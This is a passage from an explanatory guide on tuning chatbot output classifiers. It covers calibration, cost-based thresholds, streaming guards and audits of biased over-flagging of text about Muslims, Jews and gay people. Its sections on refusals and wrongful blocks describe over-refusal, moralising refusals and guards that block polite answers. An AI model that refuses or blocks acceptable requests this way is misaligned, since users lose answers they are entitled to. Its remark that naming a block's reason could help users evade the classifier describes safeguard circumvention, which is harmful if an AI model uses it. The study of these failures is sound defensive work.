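Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models and found them generally overconfident. On model-written answers, their average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%, and the researchers consider anything above 10% poor. The error also depended on which model had written the answers. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on answers by Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers by Solar. A company that changes its chatbot should therefore check the classifier's calibration again, even if it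 hasn't changed the classifier.

A newer comparison covers 13 guard models. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested them on seven datasets, three of which contain model-written answers paired with requests. The last column below averages their results for those three datasets, which matter more for an output classifier:

| Guard model | ECE, all seven datasets | ECE, three datasets of answers |
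|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 12.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 16.0% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 8.9% |

LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues developed themselves, had the lowest overall ECE of all 13 models. Unlike the others, it calculates whether a text is more likely to have been written under the label "safe" or "unsafe". On answers alone, Granite Guardian and WildGuard did slightly better.

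Calibration error differs more between datasets than it does between most models. Llama Guard 3 had an expected calibration error of 2.5% on one dataset of answers and 26.6% on another. A published average is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier's scores will match the violation rate in a particular office chatbot.

A low ECE can also be misleading. In Hu's test, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, but it missed more than half of the harmful texts. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful texts and 73% on acceptable ones, because it confidently flagged nearly everything. The problem is worse when violations are rare. If 0.1% of answers violate the rule, a classifier that gives every answer a score of 0 has an ECE of 0.1%. Developers should check calibration among the high-scoring answers, where the threshold will be, rather than rely on the overall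 ECE.

### Recalibrating on local answers

The simplest method needs no special software. The company sorts recent answers into bands by score and has people label a random selection from each band. The share of violating answers in a band is then an estimate of the true probability for that range of scores. Here are some invented results, with a cost ratio of 20 and therefore a threshold of 4.8%:

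| Score | Violating answers | Share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 4 of 400 | 1% | Show |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 12 of 400 | 3% | Show |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 28 of 400 | 7% | Block |
| 0.98 to 1.00 | 140 of 400 | 35% | Block |

The company would set its threshold at a score of 0.95. The true share in the band just below could plausibly be as high as 5.2%, so blocking those answers too might be slightly better. A mistake there would matter little, however, because showing and blocking an answer near the threshold have almost the same expected loss.

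This method includes the base-rate correction automatically, since the labelled answers come from the company's own traffic.

Researchers more often use temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's logit (the number that the sigmoid function turns into a score) by a single value called the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves extreme scores towards 0.5. For example, a score of 0.99 has a logit of about 4.6. With a temperature of 3, the logit becomes about 1.5 and the score falls to 0.82.

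A developer finds the temperature by trying different values on labelled texts and keeping the one that makes the correct labels most probable. Hu fitted it on half of the texts and checked it on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut ECE to between about a third and a sixth of its original value. Liu and colleagues also found temperature scaling useful for guard models that judge answers.

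Temperature scaling makes a classifier's scores easier to interpret as probabilities, but it never changes which of two answers scores higher, so it can't make the classifier better at telling jokes from insults. It also leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it doesn't correct for the base rate. The developer can correct for that by adding a constant to every logit. If half the answers in the test set are violations but the base rate in use is 0.1%, the constant is about −6.9. If the company has enough labels for its own answers, it is better to fit both the temperature and the constant to them.

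Recalibration works poorly for classifiers that score almost every text near 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model that writes out its reasoning before deciding. About 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those extremes would change almost no decisions. When the researchers limited false positives to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

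The researchers' own guard, which gives a score without written reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. They tested only one reasoning model, so others may behave better. A developer who wants an adjustable threshold should still plot a guard model's scores before choosing it, to check that they are spread out.

### Thresholds for each attribute

A company will probably consider some violations worse than others. With one score per attribute, it can give each attribute its own cost ratio. These ratios are invented:

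| Attribute | Cost of a miss, in wrongful blocks | Block if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 100 | 1% |
| Hate | 20 | 4.8% |
| Insult | 2 | 33% |
| Swearing | 0.5 | 67% |

The base rate also differs between attributes. Suppose a company's traffic has the same base rates as OpenAI's, 0.17% for hate and 0.55% for harassment, and its classifier is calibrated on test sets in which half the examples are violations. With a cost ratio of 20 for both attributes, it should block hate at a score of about 0.97 and harassment at about 0.90. Using the same threshold for both would imply a different cost ratio for each.

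Each extra attribute a system checks adds false positives. If it checks five attributes, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, it could wrongly block up to 5% of acceptable answers. A company should therefore measure the false-positive rate of the whole system as well as of each attribute.

Some services, such as Azure, report severity levels instead of scores. Under the cost rule, severity determines how much harm a miss does, and probability determines how likely the miss is. For example, a joke may be almost certain to be mildly insulting, while an ambiguous message may have a 10% chance of being a serious threat. A system that reports only severity or only probability can't distinguish these cases.

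Levels are easier for staff to understand than numbers, and a developer can choose "medium and above" without knowing any statistics. But they allow only a few thresholds. If blocking medium hate withholds too many acceptable answers, the only alternative may be to block just the high level. The developer should still label a sample at each level, because "medium" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability or degree of harm.

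### A middle band for human review

With human review, the company has three choices for each answer: show it, block it or send it to a person. Suppose a wrongful block costs 1, a miss costs 20 and a review costs 0.5, including the delay. If the reviewer always makes the right decision, review is cheaper than showing the answer when:

p > review cost / c_FN = 0.5 / 20 = 0.025

It is cheaper than blocking the answer when:

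p < 1 − review cost / c_FP = 1 − 0.5 / 1 = 0.5

The company should therefore show answers with a probability below 2.5%, block those above 50%, and send the rest to a reviewer. If reviewers are slower or make more mistakes, the band sent to review shrinks. Once a review is more than about 0.95 times as bad as a wrongful block, the band disappears and the company should go back to a single threshold.

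Review helps only if the classifier's mistakes fall inside the band. Hu removed the half of the texts each model was least confident about and measured the error rate on the rest. The error rate for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, but for OLMo-2-7B it was still 24.7% because the model was confidently wrong about many texts.

If a chatbot writes a million answers a day, even a band containing 1% of them requires 10,000 reviews a day, so the number of reviewers may limit the band more than the formula does. A company can then have reviewers check only the most uncertain answers, or only attributes such as threats, where a wrong decision matters most.

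### Children's products and fiction tools

For a children's homework helper, a company might decide that a miss is 200 times as bad as a wrongful block, which gives a threshold of about 0.5%. For a tool used by adult novelists, a ratio of 2 would give a threshold of 33%. These thresholds are probabilities, so the developer has to convert them into scores separately for each product.

Lowering the threshold for children can also block answers they need. A child who asks what to do about classmates calling her names needs an answer that may repeat some of those names. Wrongly blocking that answer could do more harm than wrongly blocking a joke. A company could use a more lenient threshold for advice about bullying, or show a prepared answer with a link to a helpline instead of a stock apology.

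For fiction, the main problem is that the classifier may not account for the exception. If the company's rule allows a villain to insult the Jewish tailor, an acceptable scene can contain the kind of language that raises the score. Labelled scenes from the fiction tool will probably show that a score of 0.9 means a lower probability of a violation there than in the office chatbot. A higher threshold is then justified, even if the company considers a real violation just as bad in both products.

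### What vendors advise and disclose

OpenAI says it chose its moderation thresholds to balance precision and recall for its own uses, and that other developers may need different ones. It recommends building a test set and counting correct and incorrect decisions in a table. This advice is sensible, but it leaves out where to start and what base rate underlies the scores.

Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services in 2024 and found that only Perspective had detailed guidance on thresholds, such as how to interpret a toxicity score of 0.7 compared with 0.9. Google told users of its Natural Language service, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." OpenAI recommended splitting long texts into pieces but did not explain what to do if only one piece was flagged. The vendors may have improved their documentation since then.

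The audit also suggests that poorly chosen thresholds caused some of the services' errors. One of its test sets, ToxiGen, contains many hateful statements without slurs. Perspective would score a randomly chosen hateful statement from this set higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one about 83% of the time. Yet at the threshold used in the audit, it missed 75% of the hateful statements and flagged only 1.2% of the acceptable ones. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful statements but also flagged more acceptable ones.

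Downloadable guard models can have the same problem. Lek and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every model, partly because developers often don't know the base rate in advance. On one set of answers, the smallest ShieldGemma scored 0.91 on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, but its F1 at 0.5 was only 0.26. It ranked the answers quite well but gave too few of the unsafe ones a score above 0.5. A developer who looked only at that F1 might reject a usable classifier that only needed a lower threshold.

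### Different thresholds for different groups

Suppose a threshold of 0.9 wrongly blocks 3% of acceptable answers about Muslims but only 0.5% of acceptable answers about Christians. The company could raise the threshold for answers about Muslims until the two rates match.

One reason to set separate thresholds for different groups is that a single threshold treats them unequally when the classifier's scores are biased. If harmless texts about Islam score too high, for example, the chatbot will refuse to discuss Muslims' religion with them more often, for no good reason. In the replication by Becker and colleagues, Perspective similarly produced many false positives on texts about gay people. Retraining the classifier might fix the bias, but a company that buys its classifier from a vendor can't retrain it, though it can change a threshold the same day.

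A higher threshold for answers about Muslims will also make the classifier miss more hatred of Muslims, so critics could object that the company would be tolerating more abuse of one group than of another. Separate thresholds can match the groups' false-positive rates or their recall, but usually not both.

Setting a separate threshold for each group also creates practical problems. The system has to identify which group an answer is about, and it may make mistakes, particularly if the answer never names the group. An answer about Muslim women belongs to two groups, which might have different thresholds. If there are few labelled examples per group, the thresholds could differ by chance.

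Even when a classifier has the same error rates for two groups, its flags can be correct more often for one group than for the other. Suppose it has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% for both groups, but 1% of answers about the first group violate the rule and only 0.1% of answers about the second do. About 48% of the flags will be correct for the first group and 8% for the second. Moving the thresholds can't equalize both the error rates and the share of correct flags, so a company has to decide which kind of equality it cares about.

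Under the cost rule, the company should use the same probability threshold for every group if a wrongful block is equally bad whichever group is involved, and so is a miss. But it may need to convert scores into probabilities separately for each group. A score of 0.95 might mean a 5% chance of a violation in answers about Christians and a 2% chance in answers about Muslims. Using different score thresholds would then correct a measurement error and give both groups the same standard of protection.

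This seems the most defensible use of separate thresholds, provided the company has enough labelled answers to show that the gap is real. Separate thresholds won't fix a classifier that can't tell hateful texts about a group from acceptable ones, and a company would need to replace it. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only half were toxic, and its scores separated the toxic statements from the rest about as well as chance would.

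### Choosing and testing on separate answers

A threshold chosen on a test set partly fits chance features of that sample, so the company needs to measure the errors on a separate set of answers. If the data contains several versions of the same answer, they should all go in the same set.

Choosing a decision rule on the test data can inflate scores only slightly when the developer chooses one simple rule on a lot of data. For *HaloGuard 2.0*, a classifier that checks answers as the chatbot writes them, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) searched for a single decision rule to use on six test sets. The classifier's average F1 was 83.6% on the full sets and 83.3% on halves kept out of the search.

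A company that sets a separate threshold for each combination of ten attributes and eight groups has many more chances to choose one that performs worse on new answers than it did in testing. Suppose it has 200 acceptable answers for one combination and chooses the lowest threshold that flags none of them. The observed false-positive rate is zero because the threshold was chosen to make it zero. Even if the check flagged none of 200 fresh acceptable answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 15,000 of every million acceptable answers a day.

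Very low false-positive rates take a lot of data to confirm. To check that setting B has a rate of 0.1%, a company could label 10,000 fresh acceptable answers and expect about ten false positives. Even then, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Labelling that many answers is a lot of work, but people can read the flagged ones first, and most of the rest are quick to judge.

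## What to do with a flagged answer

When a classifier flags an answer, the system can withhold it and show an apology, stop it partway, have the model write another one, rewrite the offending part, show the answer with a warning, or show it and log it for a person to review. Withholding the answer is the simplest option and sometimes the right one, but many flags are mistakes, and some offensive answers need only a small change.

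### What each option costs the user

The user loses the most when the whole answer is withheld, because one bad sentence can deprive them of a long report. Stopping partway leaves them with a fragment, and they have already read whatever came before the stop. The developer also has to handle the fragment. For example, a program that doesn't check for Microsoft's "content_filter" mark could present half a letter as a finished one.

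The user waits a few seconds for the chatbot to write another answer. In the invented example of 1,000 office chatbot answers, the classifier flagged 125, of which 45 were acceptable. Suppose the chatbot tries again in all 125 cases and the error rates stay the same. About 107 users will then get an acceptable answer instead of an apology, but two or three will get a demeaning joke that the classifier misses. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a request that led to one flagged answer is more likely to lead to another. Each new attempt also adds to the risk that the classifier will miss something, so one or two attempts should be the limit.

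Rewriting keeps most of the answer. A second model could remove a sexist sentence from Priya's reference and leave the rest alone. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a browser extension that blurs or rewrites the parts of a social media post that a user has asked to avoid, and marks the post as altered. In user studies, it increased people's sense of safety and control. But those people had chosen what to avoid, whereas a chatbot's user has not asked for any changes.

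Rewriting is a bad idea when the exact words matter. If Priya's complaint quotes what a colleague said about her dress, softening the quotation falsifies her evidence. In other cases, the system can rewrite the answer, but it should tell the user about the change and run the new version through the classifier.

A warning suits fiction and news summaries, where the user probably wants the text despite the abuse in it. It does little good with a demeaning joke about Yusuf, because it protects only the person who asked for the joke, and Yusuf will still hear it at his party. Logging an answer for later review helps the company find mistakes, but it reduces the user's privacy and doesn't protect anyone from that answer.

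This is one way an office chatbot could match these options to attributes and score bands:

| Attribute | Just below the threshold | Just above it | Far above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Show and log | Withhold and review | Withhold and review urgently |
| Hate | Show and log | Generate again | Withhold and offer an alternative |
| Stereotype | Show and log | Generate again | Generate again, then withhold if flagged |
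| Insult | Show | Generate again | Generate again, then withhold if flagged |
| Swearing | Show | Show with a warning | Rewrite |

A tool for novelists might use warnings more often, and a homework helper for children might not use them at all.

*HaloGuard 1.0* suggests sending doubtful cases to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. This seems especially worthwhile for hate speech, which the paper lists among the topics with a heavy risk of false positives. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that a guard model's error rate on text fell from 15.3% to 4.1% when it passed on the half of all cases where its confidence was lowest. A larger classifier could take over that half.

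### Safe completions

A company that trains its own model can also reduce flags by changing what the model writes. Models have traditionally learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among three responses: a full answer, a partial answer that stays within the rules, or a refusal that briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

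During training, each answer to a safety-related request earns a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for a joke linking Yusuf with bombs. In this invented example, the demeaning joke scores 0.9 × 0 = 0 and a flat refusal scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A reply that declines that joke but tells one about spreadsheets scores 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so training makes the model more likely to give that kind of reply.

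Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's answer more helpful in 30%.

The reviewers saw only requests about illicit behaviour, such as crime. Hate was one of four categories in a separate test graded by a model, where safe completions made answers to malicious requests about hate safer. The method still seems to suit hate less well than explosives, because a partial answer about explosives can leave out the dangerous details, but part of a demeaning joke is still demeaning, so the model has to offer something else. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later paper, keeps the refusal and describes steering a model to make it more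 useful by including an explanation and constructive alternatives.

Users also seem to prefer partial answers to refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated responses to requests on sensitive subjects, including one for classic jokes that could be used to offend. Flat refusals did worst. Compared with full compliance, partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as flat refusals did. The participants were acting out motives the researchers had given them, so people with a real need for an answer might react differently.

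In that study, the partial answers were deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was missing, so a user might not realise that the chatbot had left something out. Telling the user would be more honest, even if the chatbot's ratings fell a little.

A company that buys its model can't retrain it this way, but it can use the same idea. When an answer is flagged, the system can ask the model for an acceptable alternative instead of repeating the original request.

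### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing words on the screen as the model produces them. If the classifier runs only at the end, the user has already read the answer. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a choice between delaying the answer and leaving a period when unsafe text may be visible.

The delay can be long. A model that writes 20 tokens a second takes eight seconds to produce a 160-token answer, and the user would see nothing until it finished. The sample program in OpenAI's tutorial holds back the answer in this way.

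A compromise is to hold back a small part of the answer at a time. Amazon's cloud service does this by default and offers an asynchronous alternative, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that checks one sentence while the chatbot writes the next. The user sees each sentence only after it passes.

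At the same writing speed, a first sentence of about ten tokens would appear after roughly half a second. Each check took 36 milliseconds, and nearly all of them ran while the chatbot was writing. If the chatbot had waited for every check, a 16-sentence answer would have taken 576 milliseconds longer.

SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences, on average across five test sets, and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. A version of Qwen3Guard that checks every token caught about 70% that early and wrongly flagged about 9%. Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a reliable decision. The two guards also had different training data, and one of the test sets was the researchers' own, so the comparison doesn't show whether that explains the gap.

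Classifiers designed for complete answers can do badly on unfinished ones. On the researchers' own test set, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of the safe answers at some point. A developer who plans to run such a classifier after every sentence should therefore test it on unfinished answers first.

### Scoring every token with HaloGuard 2.0

HaloGuard 2.0 gives a new score after every token. It reads the user's request and the answer so far, then estimates the probability that the answer has become unsafe. It stops the answer if either of these things happens:

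- one token scores at least 0.975
- two tokens in a row score at least 0.70

Later low scores don't cancel a flag. Lenin and colleagues chose two conditions because a very short harmful answer may have only one high score, while one that drifts gradually into harm may have several moderate ones.

Suppose Priya asks why a colleague's message broke company policy, and the chatbot replies, "He called you a SLUR. That word is degrading." Here SLUR stands for the actual word. The scores are invented:

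| Token | He | called | you | a | SLUR | . | That | word | is | degrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The answer passes because the slur scores below 0.975 and the tokens on either side of it score below 0.70. A simpler rule that stopped the answer at any score of 0.9 or higher would have cut it off at the slur.

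A small change would reverse the result. If the full stop had scored 0.72, the guard would have stopped the answer just before the condemnation. The same could happen if the tokenizer split the slur into two pieces, as it often does with rare words, and both pieces scored above 0.70. Checking by sentence wouldn't necessarily help, because the condemnation is in the next sentence. Holding back two sentences would help, but it would delay the answer longer.

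The example illustrates the rule and doesn't show how HaloGuard 2.0 would score a real slur. Under HaloGuard's policy, an answer that is merely rude and gives no practical help with causing harm is safe, so Lenin and colleagues left out a test of insults, slurs and identity attacks. A company that wants to stop harassment would have to retrain HaloGuard on the company's own rule, or apply a similar stopping rule to a different classifier.

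### A guard that judged the request

The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 often failed to tell safe answers from harmful ones. The researchers tested it on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, but one was safe throughout and the other became harmful partway. The guard flagged the harmful answer and passed the safe one in only 13.9% of the pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%.

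The guard never flagged only the safe answer in a pair. If it had been classifying the answers on their content and making ordinary mistakes, it should have done so at least a few times. It apparently based its flags on the request, which was the same for both answers. On the unsafe answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

The guard has this fault because the harm began with the first token in about 98% of the unsafe training examples, so it could do well without learning to notice when an answer changed. An output classifier like this adds little to an input check, and it would block a polite refusal because the request was hateful.

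To correct the fault, Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new answers. Every safe answer had an unsafe partner written for the same request, and about half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly. The released model averages the parameters of the copy and the original. On six test sets, these were the results:

| | First version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 72.8% | 83.6% |
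| Safe answers flagged | 23.0% | 14.3% |
| Unsafe answers missed | 30.2% | 19.5% |

The improvement may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers designed the new training examples partly around the first version's errors on these same test sets, although they excluded the test answers themselves. They also don't report how many of the 332 pairs the released version gets right, so how much of the original fault remains is unclear. In an earlier round, an averaged model had a recall of only 47.6% on answers that turned harmful partway, compared with 72.6% for the retrained copy alone. A company that most wants to stop harm early might therefore prefer the copy, despite its lower F1.

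The researchers' company, Astroware AI, sells guard systems. The test sets cover harms in general, and there are no separate results for hate. A buyer should repeat the paired test with hateful and acceptable answers to the same requests.

Screening could also be too slow. When HaloGuard 2.0 checked 64 answers at once on a single chip, it processed about 42 tokens a second for each. A chatbot that wrote faster than that would have to wait for the guard or show unchecked words. Even when the guard keeps up, the user may see a few harmful words before it reacts. Lenin and colleagues therefore advise briefly holding back a short stretch of text when screening for the most severe kinds of harm.

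### What to tell the user

A notice should not accuse the user, because many flags are wrong, and even when one is correct, the model may be at fault. One sample notice in OpenAI's tutorial tells users that their input "has been flagged as inappropriate". The tutorial's notice for a withheld answer is less accusing, but it doesn't give a reason or a way to object.

Models' own refusals are often judgemental. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request could do, while 23% gave no reason and 6% cited a policy. Only 39% offered something useful instead. Among OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the share of refusals that included an apology fell from over 90% in early 2024 to at most 4% in early 2026. Li and colleagues worry that moralising could shame or provoke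 users, but they did not test how users react.

An ethical reason may be fair when someone has asked for abuse. It would be insulting in a notice to Priya, whose only offence was to quote her harasser. A better notice would say that an automatic check withheld the answer, name the general reason, admit that the check makes mistakes, and offer a next step. For example:

"An automatic check withheld this answer because it may insult a religious group. The check is sometimes wrong. Would you like a different joke?"

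In the study by Zheng and colleagues, refusals with an explanation got better ratings than those without one, particularly for transparency. Naming the reason for a refusal may help a few people work out how to get around the classifier, so giving the category but not the score or the exact phrase seems a reasonable compromise.

Appeals are harder to design because the user hasn't seen the withheld answer and can't tell whether the classifier was wrong. A reviewer would need the request and the answer, so the company would have to store them and tell users that a person may read them. A decision the next day would also be too late for a user who needs the answer the same day. For most blocked answers, an immediate second check by a slower and more accurate classifier would help more than an appeal.

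Appeals to a human reviewer make more sense when a block has lasting consequences, such as a suspended account, or keeps someone from finishing important work, such as a harassment complaint. The workload may be manageable. In the earlier example of a chatbot that writes a million answers a day, the stricter setting blocked 10,890 answers and the more lenient one blocked 1,699. If users appealed 5% of the blocks, reviewers would have about 545 cases a day under the stricter setting and 85 under the more lenient one.

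Successful appeals also give the company labelled examples of wrongful blocks. They are a biased sample, because many users will rephrase the request or give up instead of appealing.

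## Measuring what is wrongly blocked or refused

Only some users appeal when a chatbot withholds an acceptable answer, so a company has to look for these mistakes itself. Classifiers tend to flag harmless text more often when it is about Muslims, Jews or gay people, even though rules against hate exist partly to protect these groups. Models also refuse some acceptable requests, and a classifier's false-positive rate doesn't include those refusals.

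### How a group's name becomes evidence of abuse

When most of the training examples that mention a group are hateful, a classifier can learn to treat the group's name as evidence of hate, as OpenAI's early model did with "all immigrants". Hartmann and colleagues took sentences containing words for Muslims from HateXplain, a collection of labelled social media posts, and found that annotators had marked 97% of them as hateful. A classifier could score each of those sentences 0.97 based on that word alone and be well calibrated on them, but the same score would be far too high for a chatbot's answer about prayer times.

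In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, published a way to measure this problem using short template sentences that differed only in the group they named. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) report in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* that classifiers often flagged statements as plain as "I'm gay".

A classifier that relies on particular words will also miss abuse that doesn't contain them. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments to their own test accounts on Twitch, a live-streaming site, to test its automatic moderator. On some datasets, up to 94% of the hateful messages got through. The moderator removed all of these messages when the researchers added slurs to them.

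### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation*, by Hartmann and colleagues, tests for both errors in moderation services that any developer can use. The researchers sent about five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used four datasets: ToxiGen, the collection of hateful statements without slurs; Civil Comments, which has fairly long comments; HateXplain, which has short, explicit posts; and SBIC (the Social Bias Inference Corpus), which has mostly stereotypes and implied hate. The tests ran from March to August 2024, so newer versions of the services may behave differently.

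In each cell below, the first figure is the share of acceptable texts that the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful or toxic texts that it missed:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% |
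| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% |

Every service flagged more than 40% of the acceptable posts in HateXplain, where swear words and slurs raised many of the scores. The services also often missed implied hate. OpenAI's service and Perspective each missed more than half of the hateful texts in SBIC, and on ToxiGen, Amazon's missed 52% and Microsoft's 64%. Perspective's good results on Civil Comments may overstate its accuracy, because its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset. The researchers also used the highest score among each service's relevant categories, which tends to produce more flags than using a single category would.

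The services wrongly flagged text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people especially often. They also missed a lot of hate aimed at disabled people, and Microsoft's service in particular missed hate aimed at Asian and Latin American people. But a high error rate for one group may only mean that its test examples are harder. Hartmann and colleagues therefore took sentences that named a marginalised group, replaced the name with that of a more dominant group, and compared the scores. These are averages across the five services for one of the templates:

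| Sentence | Score | Replacement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Being Muslim is fun" | 0.42 | "Being Christian is fun" | 0.36 |
| "Being Jewish is fun" | 0.40 | "Being Christian is fun" | 0.36 |
| "Being LGBTQIA+ is fun" | 0.31 | "Being Straight is fun" | 0.25 |
| "Being Female is fun" | 0.16 | "Being Male is fun" | 0.18 |
| "Being Asian is fun" | 0.21 | "Being White is fun" | 0.33 |

The full test used about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and 9,200 pairs from HateXplain. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores the most, and did so in every service. The word "gay" raised them by 0.24 on average, enough to lift a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5, while "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to words for Muslims and Jews, but only in sentences that weren't hateful, probably because hateful sentences already score so high that the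 group's name can add little. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall.

Swapping group names works best in simple sentences. One real post complained that the Muslim world was ripping off Christians, and the swap turned this into a complaint that the Christian world was ripping off Christians. The swapped version makes little sense, so a difference between the two scores is weak evidence of bias.

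To find out why the services made mistakes, two of the researchers read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 missed ones. They also estimated how much each word had contributed to the score by hiding words and scoring the text again. Counterspeech made up between 6% and 9% of each service's false positives. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives but 6% of Perspective's. Descriptions of hateful views or events that did not endorse them made up 35% of Google's. Perspective had more trouble with slurs and swearing in harmless contexts.

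Implied hate was the largest identified cause of missed texts for every service. Positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" also lowered some scores. The invented sentence "Muslims are lucky this country still lets them in", for example, sounds almost friendly but treats every Muslim as a guest who could be thrown out.

Some of these mistakes may be labeling errors in the datasets. The two researchers thought that 2 to 13% of the supposed false positives, depending on the service, were actually hateful, and that 7 to 12% of the supposed misses were not. The true error rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than those in the table, but the worst are still unacceptably high.

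### Comparing groups with a ratio

Proebsting and colleagues call the wrongful flagging of text about a group "speech suppression". Their measure for services that return a simple flag is:

suppression = false-positive rate for texts about the group / false-positive rate for all texts

A value of 1 means that the service wrongly flags texts about the group as often as texts in general, and a value of 2 means twice as often. For services that return scores, the comparison used the median scores of acceptable texts instead.

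The study covered nine groups and five systems: Perspective, Google's service, OpenAI's service, Llama Guard, and Claude with a moderation prompt written by Anthropic. One set of about 544,000 short texts came from older moderation datasets. Another set of about 23,700 longer texts combined OpenAI's moderation dataset with summaries of films and television episodes. The paper calls the longer texts generative AI data, but people wrote the summaries, which stand in for stories that someone might ask a chatbot to write. The researchers counted a summary as acceptable if the film or episode had an age rating suitable for teenagers.

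These are the worst results on the longer texts for the three systems that return flags. The last column multiplies the overall rate by the ratio, except for Claude, where the paper gives the rate directly:

| System | Acceptable texts flagged | Worst-affected group | Ratio | Acceptable texts about that group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3% | Men | 5.05 | About 15% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | Non-Christian religions | 2.35 | About 14% |
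| Claude | 8% | Men | 2.96 | About 25% |

Surprisingly, men are at the top, and the plots of the films may explain this better than the word "man" does. When the researchers read 50 of the longer texts that OpenAI's service had wrongly flagged, 29 contained violence. A company that wants to screen only for hate should therefore calculate the ratio from the hate category alone. The systems also tended to flag texts about disability for self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions for hate.

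The study combined Muslims, Jews, Hindus and others into one non-Christian group, so it can't show how each fared. This was the only group with a consistent disadvantage. After the researchers adjusted for length, slurs and type of dataset, every system was more likely to flag acceptable texts about non-Christian religions, or gave them higher scores. Claude and Llama Guard were less likely than usual to flag acceptable texts about Christians.

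The study also used Dixon's templates. OpenAI had trained its moderation model on similar sentences, and the model's suppression ratio on the templates was zero or close to it for seven of the nine groups, but still 3.59 for LGBT people. Training on matched pairs apparently helped most groups but left one of the best-known biases in place.

Google's result on the templates may also explain a puzzling finding in *Lost in Moderation*. Google's service wrongly flagged a lot of text about Muslims, yet its scores changed little when Hartmann and colleagues replaced Muslims with Christians in the text. On the templates, Proebsting and colleagues found a ratio of 2.16 both for Christians and for other religions. If the service reacts to any mention of religion, swapping one religion for another won't reveal the problem. A developer should also compare each sentence with a version that doesn't mention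 religion.

The ratio can be misleading without the underlying rates. A system that flags every acceptable text has a perfect ratio of 1 for every group. Another system might flag 0.1% of acceptable texts overall and 0.5% of those about Sikhs. Its ratio of 5 looks alarming, even though it lets through 995 of every 1,000 acceptable texts about Sikhs.

### Acceptable requests that models refuse

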